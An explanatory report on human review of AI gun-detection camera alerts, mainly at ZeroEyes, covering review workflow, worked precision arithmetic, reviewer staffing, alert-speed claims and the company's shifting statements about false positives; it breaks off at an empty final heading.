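# Human review of AI gun-detection camera alerts, and whether it stops false alarms

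## How a camera alert reaches a human reviewer, and what the reviewer can change

Visual gun detection software searches live security-camera video for firearms in plain view. Schools, hospitals, businesses and military bases use it, mostly on cameras they already own. On poor footage, the software can mistake a book or a hand tool for a pistol, so several of the companies that sell it have people check each suspicious image before anyone alerts the school or the police. The best known of these companies is ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company founded in 2018 by technologists and U.S. Navy SEALs. Omnilert in Virginia and VOLT AI in Maryland also offer human review.

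The companies present the human check as the remedy for false alarms. In *Are Gun Detectors the Answer to Mass Shootings?*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2022) called the check helpful but no guarantee against errors. Another worry is that when a reviewer misses a mistake, everyone who then receives the alert has more reason to believe it.

### From the camera to the police officer

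The software checks the customer's video frame by frame. ZeroEyes says it processes more than 36,000 images a second. The software marks an image when the estimated likelihood of a gun passes a set threshold. A marked image that no person has looked at yet is a *machine flag*.

The flag then goes to a *reviewer*, a person who either discards it or passes it on. What reviewers see varies by company. ZeroEyes shows them an image with a green box around the suspected gun. Omnilert's *Real-Time Human Verification for Emerging Security Threats* lists a full still, a magnified close-up, a short video clip and a map. VOLT's reviewers watch a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment, according to Igbonoba's *AI in School Security* (2025). A flag that the reviewer passes on is a *confirmed alert*, which ZeroEyes calls a dispatch.

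The next step depends on the vendor. According to ZeroEyes' *Frequently Asked Questions*, a verified alert can go to a 911 center, on-site security staff, the police and the customer's emergency contacts, while analysts also telephone the customer's security team. Police can therefore learn of a ZeroEyes alert before anyone at the school has judged it. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitors usually forward the alert to school officials, who decide whether to involve the police. The Baltimore Banner reports that trained district staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, validate or cancel each alert, which makes them a second layer of review. With either vendor, the last step is for a dispatcher to send an officer, who may have the picture by then or only a one-sentence report of a person with a weapon.

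Many guns never reach a reviewer. None of these systems can find a gun under clothing or in a bag. ZeroEyes also excludes holstered guns, and its rule of thumb is that a gun must fill at least 0.1 percent of the frame. In a 1920 by 1080 high-definition picture, that is about 2,000 pixels, or a square roughly 45 pixels on each side. An official at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, which has tested ZeroEyes, told Armenta (*ZeroEyes technology helps detect potential firearm threats*) that the system does not alert for the guns security troops carry at their sides. VOLT is a partial exception, since its rules for reviewers cover holstered guns. Stanley's objection, which applies to all three companies, is that the method works only if the gun is visible for some time before the shooting starts, and a shooter who knows about the cameras can keep it hidden until the last moment.

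### Who does the reviewing

ZeroEyes uses its own analysts, who work in an operations center in the United States. The company says they can send an alert in as little as three to five seconds. Their center is an example of a *review center*, a room or remote team where a vendor's reviewers check flags from many customers.

VOLT employs and trains reviewers, whom it calls validators, around the world so that someone is always on shift. Its chief executive, Dmitry Sokolowski, told Igbonoba that the company tries to minimize ambiguity so that validators can decide in a split second without making mistakes. VOLT says in *AI Gun Detection That Keeps Working After the First Alert* that a reviewer checks alerts "by default" before staff are notified, which suggests that customers can change this.

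Omnilert lets the customer choose who reviews flags. It sells a monitoring service with three centers in the United States, though its descriptions don't make clear whether the monitors work for Omnilert or a contractor. A customer can instead send flags to its own security center, to a group of staff with a phone app, or to another monitoring firm. Omnilert also offers to deliver alerts to a security center "verified or unverified". If the alerts are unverified, the customer's staff are the only reviewers.

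The choice of reviewer affects what that person can know. A school employee may remember that the drama club is rehearsing this afternoon, which a validator on another continent has no way of knowing. But the employee may be teaching a class or driving home when the flag arrives. Omnilert sells its monitoring partly to customers who lack the staff to watch for alerts.

### What an alert can turn out to be

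An alert may be triggered by an object that isn't a gun or an imitation of one, by a toy, replica or lawfully carried gun, or by a real gun that poses a real threat. Only the first is a *false alarm* in the strict sense. Vendors and schools often divide alerts into just "real" and "false", and whoever is counting then puts the toys and lawful guns in whichever group suits them.

The Robinson school district in Texas, a VOLT customer, shows how common the middle group can be. Igbonoba reports that the district received weapon alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game, a prop sword from the theater, and a color guard rifle, which is a mock rifle that a marching display team spins and tosses. A reviewer who forwards the color guard alert is right about the object's shape, but the school still receives an alert about a performance.

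How reviewers handle these objects depends on their instructions. In *Detection Capabilities*, VOLT AI tells validators to escalate every firearm or blade except a holstered weapon on a uniformed officer, and to "err on the side of caution" in edge cases. Under that rule, they would escalate an alert for a plainclothes detective with a visible holster. ZeroEyes, in a handout to Iowa legislators titled *Proactive Protection from Gun Violence*, promised alerts only for brandished guns. That follows the law fairly closely, since, as Stanley notes, many states allow people to wear a holstered gun in public but typically forbid them to hold one in their hands. But it doesn't screen out toys, which people do hold in their hands. VOLT AI's *How VOLT works* lists props, costume pieces and toys as look-alikes that "can be set aside", and then mentions a Nerf gun that raised an alert at a school, Aspen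 Academy.

### The arithmetic of a two-stage filter

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software produces 1,000 alerts and 10 of them show guns. *Precision*, the share of alerts at a given stage that show a gun, is 1 percent before review. Reviewers then pass on 95 percent of the 10 true alerts and 2 percent of the 990 false ones. That leaves an average of 9.5 true alerts and 19.8 false ones, which raises precision to about 32 percent.

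So the reviewers have removed 98 percent of the false flags, but two in three of the alerts they confirm are still false. A vendor and a critic could each cite the figure that suits them without misreporting anything.

The 2 percent matters most here. A *false confirmation* is a reviewer's decision to pass on a flag that shows no gun, and the *false confirmation rate* is the share of gun-free flags that reviewers pass on. If it falls to 0.1 percent, the same 1,000 flags yield about one false confirmed alert, and precision reaches 91 percent. The number of real guns in the pile matters about as much:

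| Guns among 1,000 flags | False confirmation rate | True confirmed alerts | False confirmed alerts | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 91% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.95 | 20.0 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 1.0 | 49% |

Review multiplies the odds that a flag shows a gun by the pass rate for flags that show a gun divided by the pass rate for gun-free flags. In the first row, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.02, or 47.5, which gives odds of 47.5 to 99. To reach 99 percent precision from the same starting odds, reviewers could pass only about one gun-free flag in 10,000. At a school where nobody shows a gun all year, precision is zero however good the reviewers are, because every confirmed alert there is a toy or a mistake.

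Real figures of this kind are scarce. According to Matthews, Maryland's inspector general for education found that monitoring removed 96 percent of what Omnilert's software flagged in Baltimore County, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts passed on to the district required a call to police. The second figure shows that emergencies can still be rare among the alerts that remain after strong filtering, but it doesn't measure precision, because some of those alerts involved replicas.

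The example treats the number of flags as fixed, but in practice vendors set it with the reviewers in mind. ZeroEyes says it puts detection ahead of minimizing false positives because its analysts filter them out. According to Armenta's account of Tyndall, anything that even remotely resembles a gun triggers an alert, and people sort it out. Suppose a looser setting turns 1,000 flags with 10 guns into 3,000 flags with 11. If reviewers wrongly confirm 2 percent of false flags, the looser setting flags one more gun but adds 40 false confirmed alerts, and the share of confirmed alerts that show a real gun drops from 32 to 15 percent. This probably overstates the increase in false alerts, because the extra flags would tend to be weak resemblances that reviewers reject easily. Still, some of the false flags that vendors credit reviewers with removing would not have been raised if there were no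 reviewers to check them.

### What review cannot fix

A reviewer sees only what the software has flagged. If the software flags 80 percent of the guns that come into view and reviewers pass 95 percent of those, 76 percent get through, and even perfect review could not raise that above 80 percent. A student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville has sued Omnilert, alleging that its system was running and did not identify the shooter's handgun before the shots. Matthews notes that no court has established this. If the allegation is true, reviewers had no image of the gun to judge before the shooting began.

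Reviewers can also discard a flag that does show a gun. This is a *wrongful rejection*, and it accounts for the half a gun missing from the worked example. A reviewer who demands a clearer picture before confirming will mistake fewer books for guns but will also reject more pistols. VOLT instructs its reviewers to err on the side of caution, which means passing on uncertain flags. VOLT AI's *AI Weapon Detection Mistakes* (2025) quotes the ACLU's Chad Marlow, who expects reviewers to lean that way even without such an instruction, because a computer has just flagged a gun and seconds may count. VOLT was using the quotation against a competitor, but the same pressure would apply to its own validators.

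### When people and software make the same mistake

Omnilert says that computers make mistakes, but "not the same mistakes a human makes." Human review relies on this assumption. If it holds, a person will catch most of the software's mistakes.

Research on image recognition partly supports human review. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared thirteen image classifiers with three sets of human labels on photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats, ships and trucks. The classifiers were more accurate overall, at 84.5 to 90 percent against about 82 percent for people. But the classifiers tended to repeat one another's mistakes, while people made different ones, and people did better on images where the classifiers had low confidence. These results are encouraging for review, but the classifiers also did badly on the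 images that people found hard, as measured by how long people took and how much they disagreed.

For gun detection, this suggests two sorts of false flag. Many will be errors peculiar to the software, which a person can dismiss at a glance. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) describes a detector that marked a student's book as a gun until the researchers added information about body pose. The rest will be images that are hard for anybody. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists four things that make guns hard for software to detect, nearly all of which would also trouble a person: a tiny object, poor video, a blocked view, or a similar object at an unusual angle.

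The average false confirmation rate doesn't show whether reviewers' errors are random or concentrated on a few hard images. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm 2 percent of 990 false flags, or 19.8 on average. If the errors are random, adding a second, independent reviewer would cut that to about 0.4. But if nobody would ever confirm 970 of the flags and each reviewer confirms the other 20 with 99 percent probability, the second reviewer would cut it only to 19.6.

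There is some evidence that people tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) analyzed how people and models name objects in distorted pictures. Under moderate distortion, people's errors overlapped more with other people's than with any model's. The difference was smaller under heavy blurring, which is roughly what a distant camera produces. So having one person check the software probably adds more than having a second person check the first, and both checks probably add least on the worst footage.

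Neither study used guns or security video, so we can only guess how large the hard group is in practice. Participants also gave their answers without first seeing the machine's. A person reviewing gun alerts, however, starts with an image the software has already flagged, which encourages *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking.

### Two hypotheses

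One hypothesis is that with human review, far fewer gun-free alerts reach schools and police than the software produces, and reviewers dismiss few alerts that show real guns. The vendors have claimed at least this much. ZeroEyes told Iowa legislators that people verify its alerts "to ensure no false alerts", and its page about its operations center has said that human verification "ensures zero false positives". What appears to be a newer version of that page says "minimizes" instead, which the arithmetic can support. Testing the hypothesis requires counts of the software's flags and of confirmed alerts, and a record of what each one turned out to be.

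Review may also make the false alarms that pass it seem more credible than they should. Evidence of this would come from what people do after a reviewer confirms an alert: whether a principal looks at the picture again, whether a dispatcher passes on any doubt, and how an officer approaches the person. Vendors do promote review as a reason to trust their alerts. ZeroEyes' *Trusted by Design* (2025) presents human verification as the way to close a "credibility gap", on the grounds that no one trusts a machine to make the final call. ZeroEyes also tells customers they can trust that an alert it sends is "a real threat that requires a response." Sample alerts in another version of VOLT AI's *How VOLT works* carry the line "Verified by the VOLT review team".

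Both hypotheses can be true of the same system. In the worked example, reviewers spare the school about 970 false alarms but pass on about 20 others as confirmed. How much the school should trust a confirmed alert depends on precision, the share of confirmed alerts that are correct. At 91 percent, it is sensible for a principal to lock the doors before investigating. At 32 percent, a lockdown may still be worth it, given the harm a missed shooter could do, but an officer who arrives certain that the person in the picture is armed will be wrong about two times in three.

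## The ZeroEyes operations center: staff, procedure and speed

At ZeroEyes, shift workers in two rooms decide which flags become confirmed alerts. One room is in Conshohocken, Pennsylvania, near Philadelphia, and the other is in Honolulu. Together they cover customers in 46 states, according to *Conshohocken‑based ZeroEyes uses AI to detect weapons and prevent violence nationwide*, a report for a Philadelphia television station (Ileto, 2026). Honolulu is five or six hours behind Pennsylvania, so an evening shift there can cover the early morning in the eastern states.

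### What the customer pays for

ZeroEyes sells subscriptions priced by the camera. Larger customers pay less per camera, and customers who pay by the year get 20 percent off, according to ZeroEyes' *Choose Your Plan*. Every plan includes hardware and round-the-clock review. The customer typically adds a device to its network that analyzes the video on site. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *From Surveillance to Situational Awareness*, the company's chief strategy officer, Kieran Carroll, compared what leaves the network after a detection to a text message.

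The Chicago Transit Authority's contracts give some idea of the cost. Its *CTA Leverages Extensive Security Camera Network to Pilot Gun Detection Technology* (2024) announced a 12-month contract worth up to $200,000. The Trace (2024) put the number of cameras at roughly 250, or about $800 a camera. The authority later approved $1.2 million to cover 1,500 cameras through the summer of 2026, according to Security Today's *CTA expanding gun-detecting camera surveillance program*. That is also $800 a camera, so the bigger order doesn't seem to have brought a discount, although the two contracts may run for different lengths of time.

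Philadelphia's transit agency, SEPTA, paid less. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported a price of $63,000 for a six-month pilot, and Vision Systems Design reported a plan for about 300 cameras. At that rate, a full year would cost about $420 a camera. A school board paper, *Weapon Detection System* (2024), gives an annual cost of about $156,000 for one district but not the number of cameras covered.

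Few of these customers could afford to do this review themselves. A job-fair listing by ZeroEyes (2024) offered reviewers $25 an hour. At that rate, staffing one position around the clock for a year costs about $219,000 in wages, more than the entire Chicago pilot cost. ZeroEyes can spread that expense over thousands of locations.

The company also presents the reviewers as its main advantage over competitors. In ZeroEyes' *Second Watch*, a veteran on the staff says that the AI is incredible but that "our people are the service." Intel's *Automated Optical AI Firearm Detection* also singles out in-house verification as the company's distinguishing feature (Intel's venture arm is an investor). Some customers find this convincing. In Security Informed's *ZeroEyes*, Bryan Carper, a director of security, says a neighboring district bought a different system and had so many false positives that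 the staff began ignoring the alarms.

In-house review can also help ZeroEyes politically. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ZeroEyes raises $53 million, employs over 150* describes bills that would have paid for gun detection in Missouri and Kansas. Rob Huberty, a ZeroEyes co-founder and its chief operating officer, said the legislation the company supported would have required image reviewers to hold federal and industry certifications, which ZeroEyes' staff have. Both governors vetoed the bills, saying they favored one supplier.

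According to Inside Unmanned Systems, many federal agencies that use ZeroEyes review the flags themselves, so the company's statements about its reviewers don't necessarily apply there.

### Who the reviewers are

ZeroEyes doesn't appear to have published how many reviewers it employs. According to the Inquirer, the whole company had more than 150 employees in 2024, about half of them in the Philadelphia area. A company release in Police Magazine, *ZeroEyes Marks Successful 2025 Highlighted by Rapid Growth, Expanded Partnerships* (2026), says the operations center doubled in size in 2025 but gives no headcount.

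The company's descriptions of the reviewers' backgrounds differ slightly. ZeroEyes' *Supplier Response* (2023), a bid to a Texas purchasing body for schools, promised centers staffed by "highly trained former military veterans". Ileto reports that nearly all the reviewers are former military or police. *Second Watch* says only that many are. ZeroEyes' current job advertisement lists military and police work as preferred experience, alongside call centers and customer support. The 2024 listing also put military and police experience under "preferred" rather than among the requirements.

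It's unclear how much a military background helps with this task. Someone who has carried a rifle knows how people hold one, and may be calmer when calling a 911 center. But much of the job is deciding whether a few dozen blurry pixels show a pistol or a phone, and ZeroEyes hasn't published evidence that veterans do this better than other people.

Reviewers work four ten-hour shifts a week, with weekends and holidays in rotation. At $25 an hour, that comes to $52,000 a year. In an earlier advertisement, ZeroEyes asked for people who could watch alerts "for hours at a time with unwavering focus." The phrase "monitoring blocks" in the current advertisement suggests that reviewers take turns watching the images. They also troubleshoot customers' cameras and servers, write tickets and help with drills.

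The training described in the advertisements is mostly for technical support. ZeroEyes offers to pay for professional certifications and wants reviewers to learn topics including networking, the command line and cybersecurity. Neither advertisement mentions a test of how well reviewers tell guns from other objects. The company may well run one, for instance by adding images with known answers to the queue, but a customer would have to ask whether it does.

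### From the green box to the 911 call

Huberty told Ileto that a flag takes about a second to reach a reviewer's screen. The reviewer enlarges the boxed image and either presses a "dispatch" button or marks the flag as a false positive. The technician who demonstrated the job to Ileto described the decision as "gun or no gun." ZeroEyes says a reviewer can verify the image in under one second.

A 2026 leaflet, *Inside the ZeroEyes Operations Center*, makes the decision sound much harder. According to the leaflet, the reviewer checks whether the firearm is real, what the person is doing with it and who else might be at risk, using any other available camera angles. After confirming the gun, the reviewer also assesses how urgent the situation is. Nobody does all that in under a second, so the one-second figure probably describes easy images, such as an obvious umbrella, while ambiguous ones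 take longer. The ambiguous images are also the most likely to produce a false confirmation, and ZeroEyes doesn't say how long reviewers spend on them.

A single reviewer can apparently confirm an alert. ZeroEyes describes one person pressing the button, with colleagues helping afterward, and doesn't mention a second opinion.

Pressing "dispatch" sends the alert to the phones and computers of the people the customer has chosen. If the customer has a link through RapidSOS, a service that passes emergency data to 911 centers, the local 911 center receives the same alert. One reviewer then calls the site to check that someone has seen the alert, while another calls 911. Without the RapidSOS link, reviewers phone the police dispatcher and describe what they saw, so the dispatcher may have to rely on a stranger's account of the image.

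The leaflet says the center stays in contact with responders until the authorities confirm that the scene is secure. But ZeroEyes doesn't consider itself responsible for how the police act on an alert. Sam Alaimo, another co-founder, told The Trace that this was "not our business" and added, "We just give them the evidence." That seems to slightly understate the company's role, since the dispatcher also hears that a trained person has looked at the image and concluded it shows a gun.

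### What "three to five seconds" measures

The three to five seconds that ZeroEyes advertises, usually with "as fast as" or "as little as" in front, is a best case and not a measure of how long an alert usually takes. Suppose that out of 100 alerts, one takes 4 seconds, 89 take 20 seconds and 10 take two minutes. A company could truthfully advertise "as fast as 4 seconds", but the median would be 20 seconds, and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95 of the 100 alerts arrive, would be two minutes. A school planning a lockdown would want to know the median and the 95th percentile, and ZeroEyes doesn't seem to have published either.

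The company also starts and stops the clock in different places:

| Where the figure appears | Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroEyes, web page on the center | As little as 3–5 seconds | Reviewer has verified the gun | Notification |
| ZeroEyes, 2026 leaflet | As fast as 3–5 seconds | Not stated, apparently the flag | Reviewer has verified the gun |
| Police Magazine, company release | As quickly as 3–5 seconds | Detection by the software | Alert to police and local security |
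| ZeroEyes, subscription page | As fast as 3 seconds, "under optimal conditions" | Detection by the software | Alert delivered |
| ZeroEyes, 2023 bid | Under 10 seconds | Detection by the software | Dispatch to the customer |
| Chicago Transit Authority | Often under one minute | Detection by the software | Police notified |

Read literally, the first two rows describe consecutive steps that would together take at least six to ten seconds. That total fits the ten seconds in the bid better than it fits the usual slogan. The bid's figure is also the only company figure in the table without "as fast as", so it is the only one that a slow alert could contradict.

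Chicago's figure doesn't necessarily contradict the others. An app notification can arrive in five seconds, but a reviewer who has to call a 911 center could easily spend most of a minute getting an answer, explaining who is calling and giving the location. The figure was also a forecast, because the authority published it when it announced the pilot.

None of these figures include how long a gun is in view before the software flags it, or how long it takes someone to read the alert. ZeroEyes says in its FAQ that customers' networks are "often the limiting factor" and that alerts may be late where the Wi-Fi or mobile connection is weak.

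Still, three to five seconds is believable as a minimum. If the flag takes a second to arrive and an easy image takes another second to judge, the alert could arrive over a good connection one or two seconds later. It is harder to say how often alerts are that fast.

### The few times anyone held a stopwatch

The most detailed published test dates from August 2019, when about 60 police officers took part in two days of active-shooter drills at Rancocas Valley Regional High School in New Jersey. In the first set of drills, officers relied on simulated 911 calls and on what role-players told them. In the second set, dispatchers had images from the ZeroEyes software and could tell the officers where the shooter was. ZeroEyes (2019) reported in a case study that this halved the average time between the first notification and contact with the shooter.

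This result measures how quickly police can find a shooter once they know where to look. It doesn't measure how fast the review is, because timing started at the notification, after any review would have ended. The case study lists human monitoring as a feature of the product but doesn't say whether a reviewer took part in the drills. It also gives no times in seconds or minutes. The comparison probably overstates the software's benefit somewhat, since the drills with ZeroEyes came second, when the officers had already practiced in the building.

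According to Audacy, SEPTA ran a blind test in which plainclothes officers carried guns past 20 digital and 20 analog cameras. SEPTA could have used the test to time the whole process, from a gun coming into view to an alert reaching someone's phone, but if it did, it does not seem to have published the results. ZeroEyes blamed its disappointing performance at SEPTA on old, grainy cameras.

Accounts of real alerts are less precise about timing. ZeroEyes' *Real World Gun Detection. Real World Results* describes a late-night alert near a university campus, after which police recovered several firearms. According to its timeline, the first officer arrived "within minutes" and others "shortly after". In CBS News' *Head of security at Navy Pier says AI gun detection has been*, the security director of Navy Pier, a Chicago tourist attraction, says that alerts arrive "within seconds". He is a customer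 with no obvious reason to understate the delay, and he has presumably received many alerts, so his impression is some evidence of their speed.

The average police response to an active shooter takes about twelve minutes, according to the 2019 case study, so ten more seconds of looking at an image would add 1.4 percent. The delay matters more for people inside the building, because they can lock a door almost at once and a shooter can fire many rounds in ten seconds. But where the main effect of an alert is to send police, a longer look at ambiguous images would be worthwhile if it prevented even some false confirmations.

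### Why the software flags so much

ZeroEyes sets its software loosely and lets reviewers remove the false positives. This makes sense if we count only the reviewers' time, because they can't recover a gun that the software missed, but a false flag takes them only a few seconds to review. At $25 an hour and three seconds an image, 1,000 extra false flags cost about $21 in wages, which almost any company would pay to catch one more real gun.

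But if reviewers wrongly confirm one gun-free flag in 1,000, those extra flags also produce, on average, one more false confirmed alert. ZeroEyes pays the $21 in wages, but the false alert sends a school into lockdown, and someone may meet armed officers because of what they were holding. How loosely to set the software therefore depends heavily on the false confirmation rate, particularly for the extra flags that a looser setting lets in.

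Reviewers' decisions may also affect future settings. Their job includes telling the engineers how the model is performing, and ZeroEyes says it stores detection images, including false positives, to improve the software. If this works, false flags per camera should fall over time. The company could then reduce its reviewers' load or lower the threshold again to catch more guns.

### How many images each reviewer sees

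ZeroEyes' figure of 36,000 images a second works out to 3.1 billion a day, which matches Intel's "over three billion images daily". At that volume, even one false flag per million images would create about 3,000 false flags a day to review, and one per ten million would create about 300. The true rate is not public, although a company that keeps its detection images can presumably calculate it.

The average time available for each flag is the number of reviewers on duty multiplied by the 86,400 seconds in a day, divided by the number of flags. The staffing levels here are invented:

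| False flags | Flags per day | Time per flag, 5 reviewers on duty | Time per flag, 10 reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10 million images | 300 | 24 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 1 per million | 3,000 | 2.4 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 1 per 100,000 | 30,000 | 14 seconds | 29 seconds |

The job advertisement suggests that the bottom row is much closer than the others. Applicants are told to expect "hundreds to thousands of still images per shift". A reviewer who sees 1,000 images in ten hours gets one every 36 seconds on average, or more often if the images come only during monitoring blocks. If ten reviewers were on duty around the clock, they would work 24 ten-hour shifts a day. At 1,000 images a shift, they would see 24,000 a day, or one for every 130,000 images the software analyzes. This is a rough guess, since the number of reviewers is unknown and one person waving a phone might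 generate several images.

Even the bottom row leaves time for more than a one-second glance, but these are averages, and reviewers have less time per image during busy periods. ZeroEyes says that false positives "vary greatly" with the human activity in view, so flags probably bunch up when students change classes or a train empties onto a platform. Images can also arrive together by chance. With 30,000 flags a day and five reviewers, a new flag would almost never have to wait if each image took about a second. If each took ten seconds, a standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and variable review times, implies that 37 percent of flags would find all five reviewers busy, and any of those flags could show a real gun. To give reviewers ten seconds per image without that delay, the company would need to hire more people, send them fewer flags or put the most suspicious images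 at the front of the queue.

Hardly any of the images show a gun. In its release in Police Magazine, the company reports just over 1,000 confirmed gun detections since 2023, or roughly one a day across both centers. If ten reviewers are on duty and each sees 1,000 images a shift, a reviewer would see a real gun about once in six weeks, after some 24,000 other images.

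## What ZeroEyes discloses about its errors

ZeroEyes doesn't seem to have published any count of its mistakes. It has published several counts of the guns it has found, but they are hard to reconcile.

### How many guns

The lowest count is just over 1,000 confirmed detections since 2023. ZeroEyes' *Guns In Plain Sight* (2025), a marketing report with separate editions for schools and businesses, gives much higher counts.

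| Where the figure appears | Period | Count | What ZeroEyes calls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroEyes, 2025 report | 2023 | 567 | "True positive visible firearms" |
| ZeroEyes, 2025 report | 2024 | 1,290 | "True positive visible firearms" |
| ZeroEyes, 2025 report | 2025, as of July | 2,273 | "True positive visible firearms" |
| ZeroEyes, company release, January 2026 | Since 2023 | Over 1,000 | "Verified alerts of confirmed gun detections" |
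| ZeroEyes, FAQ, 2026 | Not stated | Over 1,000 | "Verified dispatches of actual weapons" |

The three figures in the 2025 report add up to 4,130. Even if they are running totals, the last one is more than twice the 1,000 that ZeroEyes said it had passed six months later. "Over 1,000" is true of 4,130 but an odd way to describe it, so the two documents presumably count different things. The report might include guns that reviewers recognized but didn't send out, such as a police officer's, but ZeroEyes doesn't explain. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo was closer to the report's figure when he spoke of "thousands of real brandished firearms" in Matter News' *AI weapon-detection systems make their way to central Ohio schools*.

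It's also unclear what ZeroEyes counts as a true detection. The 2025 report defines a detection event as a "confirmed sighting with alert data" and a visible firearm as a "weapon seen on camera feed." Neither definition requires anyone to find the gun. If a reviewer's confirmation is enough, a mistaken confirmation will count as true until somebody reports it and ZeroEyes corrects its records. The company probably hears about many mistakes, since its analysts phone the site. But if a reviewer mistakes a man's umbrella for a gun and the man leaves before anyone arrives, the error may stay in the records as a true detection.

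For 2026, ZeroEyes has begun publishing different figures. Its *Human-Verified Threat Detection* lists 4,659 "customer notifications" through October 31, meaning verified alerts sent to customers and responders, and more than 160 "apprehensions", in which police or security staff physically stopped or detained the person in the alert. ZeroEyes notes that "an arrest or criminal charge is not required." The definition doesn't mention finding a weapon either, so it would seem to include a student whom police stop and search over a toy rifle.

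Apprehensions come to about 3.4 percent of notifications. The other notifications may still have been correct, because the person may have left or had a right to carry the gun, or the customer may never have told ZeroEyes what happened. The company says it does not claim that these outcomes prevented shootings.

The notifications may not all concern guns. ZeroEyes now also sells detection of knives and intruders, and its home page gives the 4,659 figure for its whole business. But *Visual Firearm Detection*, a ZeroEyes page about firearms alone, gives the same number.

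### Why these counts give no error rate

The number of real guns detected doesn't show how many false alarms reviewers also confirmed. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 1,000 alerts that really showed guns. If they also confirmed 10 that didn't, precision, the share of confirmed alerts that showed guns, is 99 percent. If they confirmed 1,000 that didn't, it is 50 percent, and with 5,000 it is 17 percent. The company could announce the same 1,000 guns in each case. An increase in the count doesn't show precision either, since the company may only have added cameras.

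Each of the error rates that a customer might want needs two numbers:

| Rate | Calculation | What ZeroEyes publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Precision after review | Confirmed alerts that show a gun, divided by all confirmed alerts | Both, but for different periods and perhaps different kinds of alert |
| False confirmation rate | Gun-free flags that reviewers confirm, divided by all gun-free flags | Neither |
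| Wrongful rejection rate | Flags showing a gun that reviewers reject, divided by all flags showing a gun | Neither |

Precision, the share of notifications that show a real gun, is the closest to being calculable, but the published figures leave a wide range. The 2026 notifications average 466 a month. Real guns would account for 70 percent of them at the pace in the 2025 report, about 325 a month, but only 6 percent at the pace implied by the January 2026 release, about 28 a month. I wouldn't take either as an estimate, because the company has been growing and some notifications may be about knives. A school board can't tell from these figures whether most notifications show a gun.

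The 2025 report states that "approximately 124,000 images were processed each day" but never defines "processed". The figure can't include every image the software analyzes, which the company puts at about three billion a day. It might be the number of images sent to reviewers, the denominator needed to calculate their error rate. If so, about one in 35,000 of those images led to a true detection in 2024, and reviewers who wrongly confirmed just one in 35,000 would have sent out as many false alerts as true ones. At 3,000 images a shift, reviewing 124,000 a day would take about 70 full-time reviewers, or roughly half of the company's 2024 workforce, which is possible.

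ZeroEyes also doesn't disclose the number of flags per camera, the share that reviewers reject, how many confirmed alerts involved toys or lawfully carried guns, or who appears in the mistaken alerts. The company told Iowa legislators that "biases aren't an issue" because its software looks only for guns. That argument applies to the software but not to the reviewers, who see the person holding the object. Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, a computer scientist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Matter News that a reviewer's initial bias will matter when decisions take seconds, and that false positives won't fall equally on different groups. Checking either side's claim would require a breakdown of the false alerts.

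### Five alerts at William & Mary

The College of William & Mary in Virginia is one of the few customers whose alerts are public. It pays $82,600 a year for ZeroEyes on as many as 400 cameras, according to *Associate Vice President for Public Safety Cliff Everton addresses Senate* in the student newspaper, The Flat Hat. On March 31, 2026, Everton told student senators that the college had received five notifications since January. He called all of them "non-lethal" and gave a mock musket and a Nerf gun as examples. *Student Assembly hosts Division of Public Safety for conversation on Flock surveillance*, also in The Flat Hat, reports that the system had still detected only such objects as of the end of April.

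None of the first five alerts involved a real gun. If 45 percent of alerts on this campus were for real guns, five in a row without one would happen only about 5 percent of the time, so the true share there is probably lower. These alerts are weak evidence about other sites, because the college is next to Colonial Williamsburg, a living-history museum, and may see more muskets than most.

The student newspaper called the five alerts false positives and Matter News called them false alarms, while Alaimo responded that most ZeroEyes customers had never received a false positive. Imitation guns set off the five alerts, so the alerts were not, strictly speaking, false alarms. ZeroEyes argues in the 2025 report that a realistic imitation can pose a critical threat. But ZeroEyes also says in that report that the system "automatically filters out" replicas and toys, which it evidently didn't do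 here.

Alaimo's claim that most customers have never had a false positive is compatible with many false alarms. If about 690 false alarms were spread at random among 1,000 customers, half of the customers could have had none. The total could be higher still if false alarms cluster at a few sites with bad cameras. The customers with no false positives also include any who signed up last month and haven't had one yet.

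### From "zero" to "minimizes" and back to "eliminating"

ZeroEyes describes what review achieves in several ways, and dated copies of its pages and handouts show how the wording has varied:

| Date of copy | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2024 | ZeroEyes, handout to Iowa legislators | "to ensure no false alerts" |
| September 2025 | ZeroEyes, operations center page | "reduce or eliminate false alarms" |
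| December 2025 | ZeroEyes, *Trusted by Design* | "helps to eliminate false positives" |
| April 14, 2026 | ZeroEyes, operations center page | "ensures zero false positives" |
| June 7, 2026 | ZeroEyes, operations center page at another address | "minimizes false positives" |
| November 28, 2026 | ZeroEyes, platform page | "eliminating false positives" |
| December 3, 2026 | ZeroEyes, firearm detection page | "helps reduce false positives" |

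The April and June pages are otherwise almost the same, although the June one also lacks the earlier promise of an "immediate, accurate response." The company doesn't appear to have explained the difference. It has not retreated steadily from an absolute claim, since the 2025 wording was more cautious than that of April 2026, and "eliminating" was still on the platform page in November. The strongest version may be the oldest. When SEPTA's pilot was starting, ZeroEyes' technology chief, Tim Sulzer, told Vision Systems Design that human monitoring made sure that "zero false alarms ever reach the end customer."

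A single false confirmation disproves a claim that there are none, and at least two were publicly known by April 2026, in Clute, Texas, and Oviedo, Florida. The word "minimizes" is much safer for the company because it is compatible with almost any number of false alarms.

### The evidence in the company's favor

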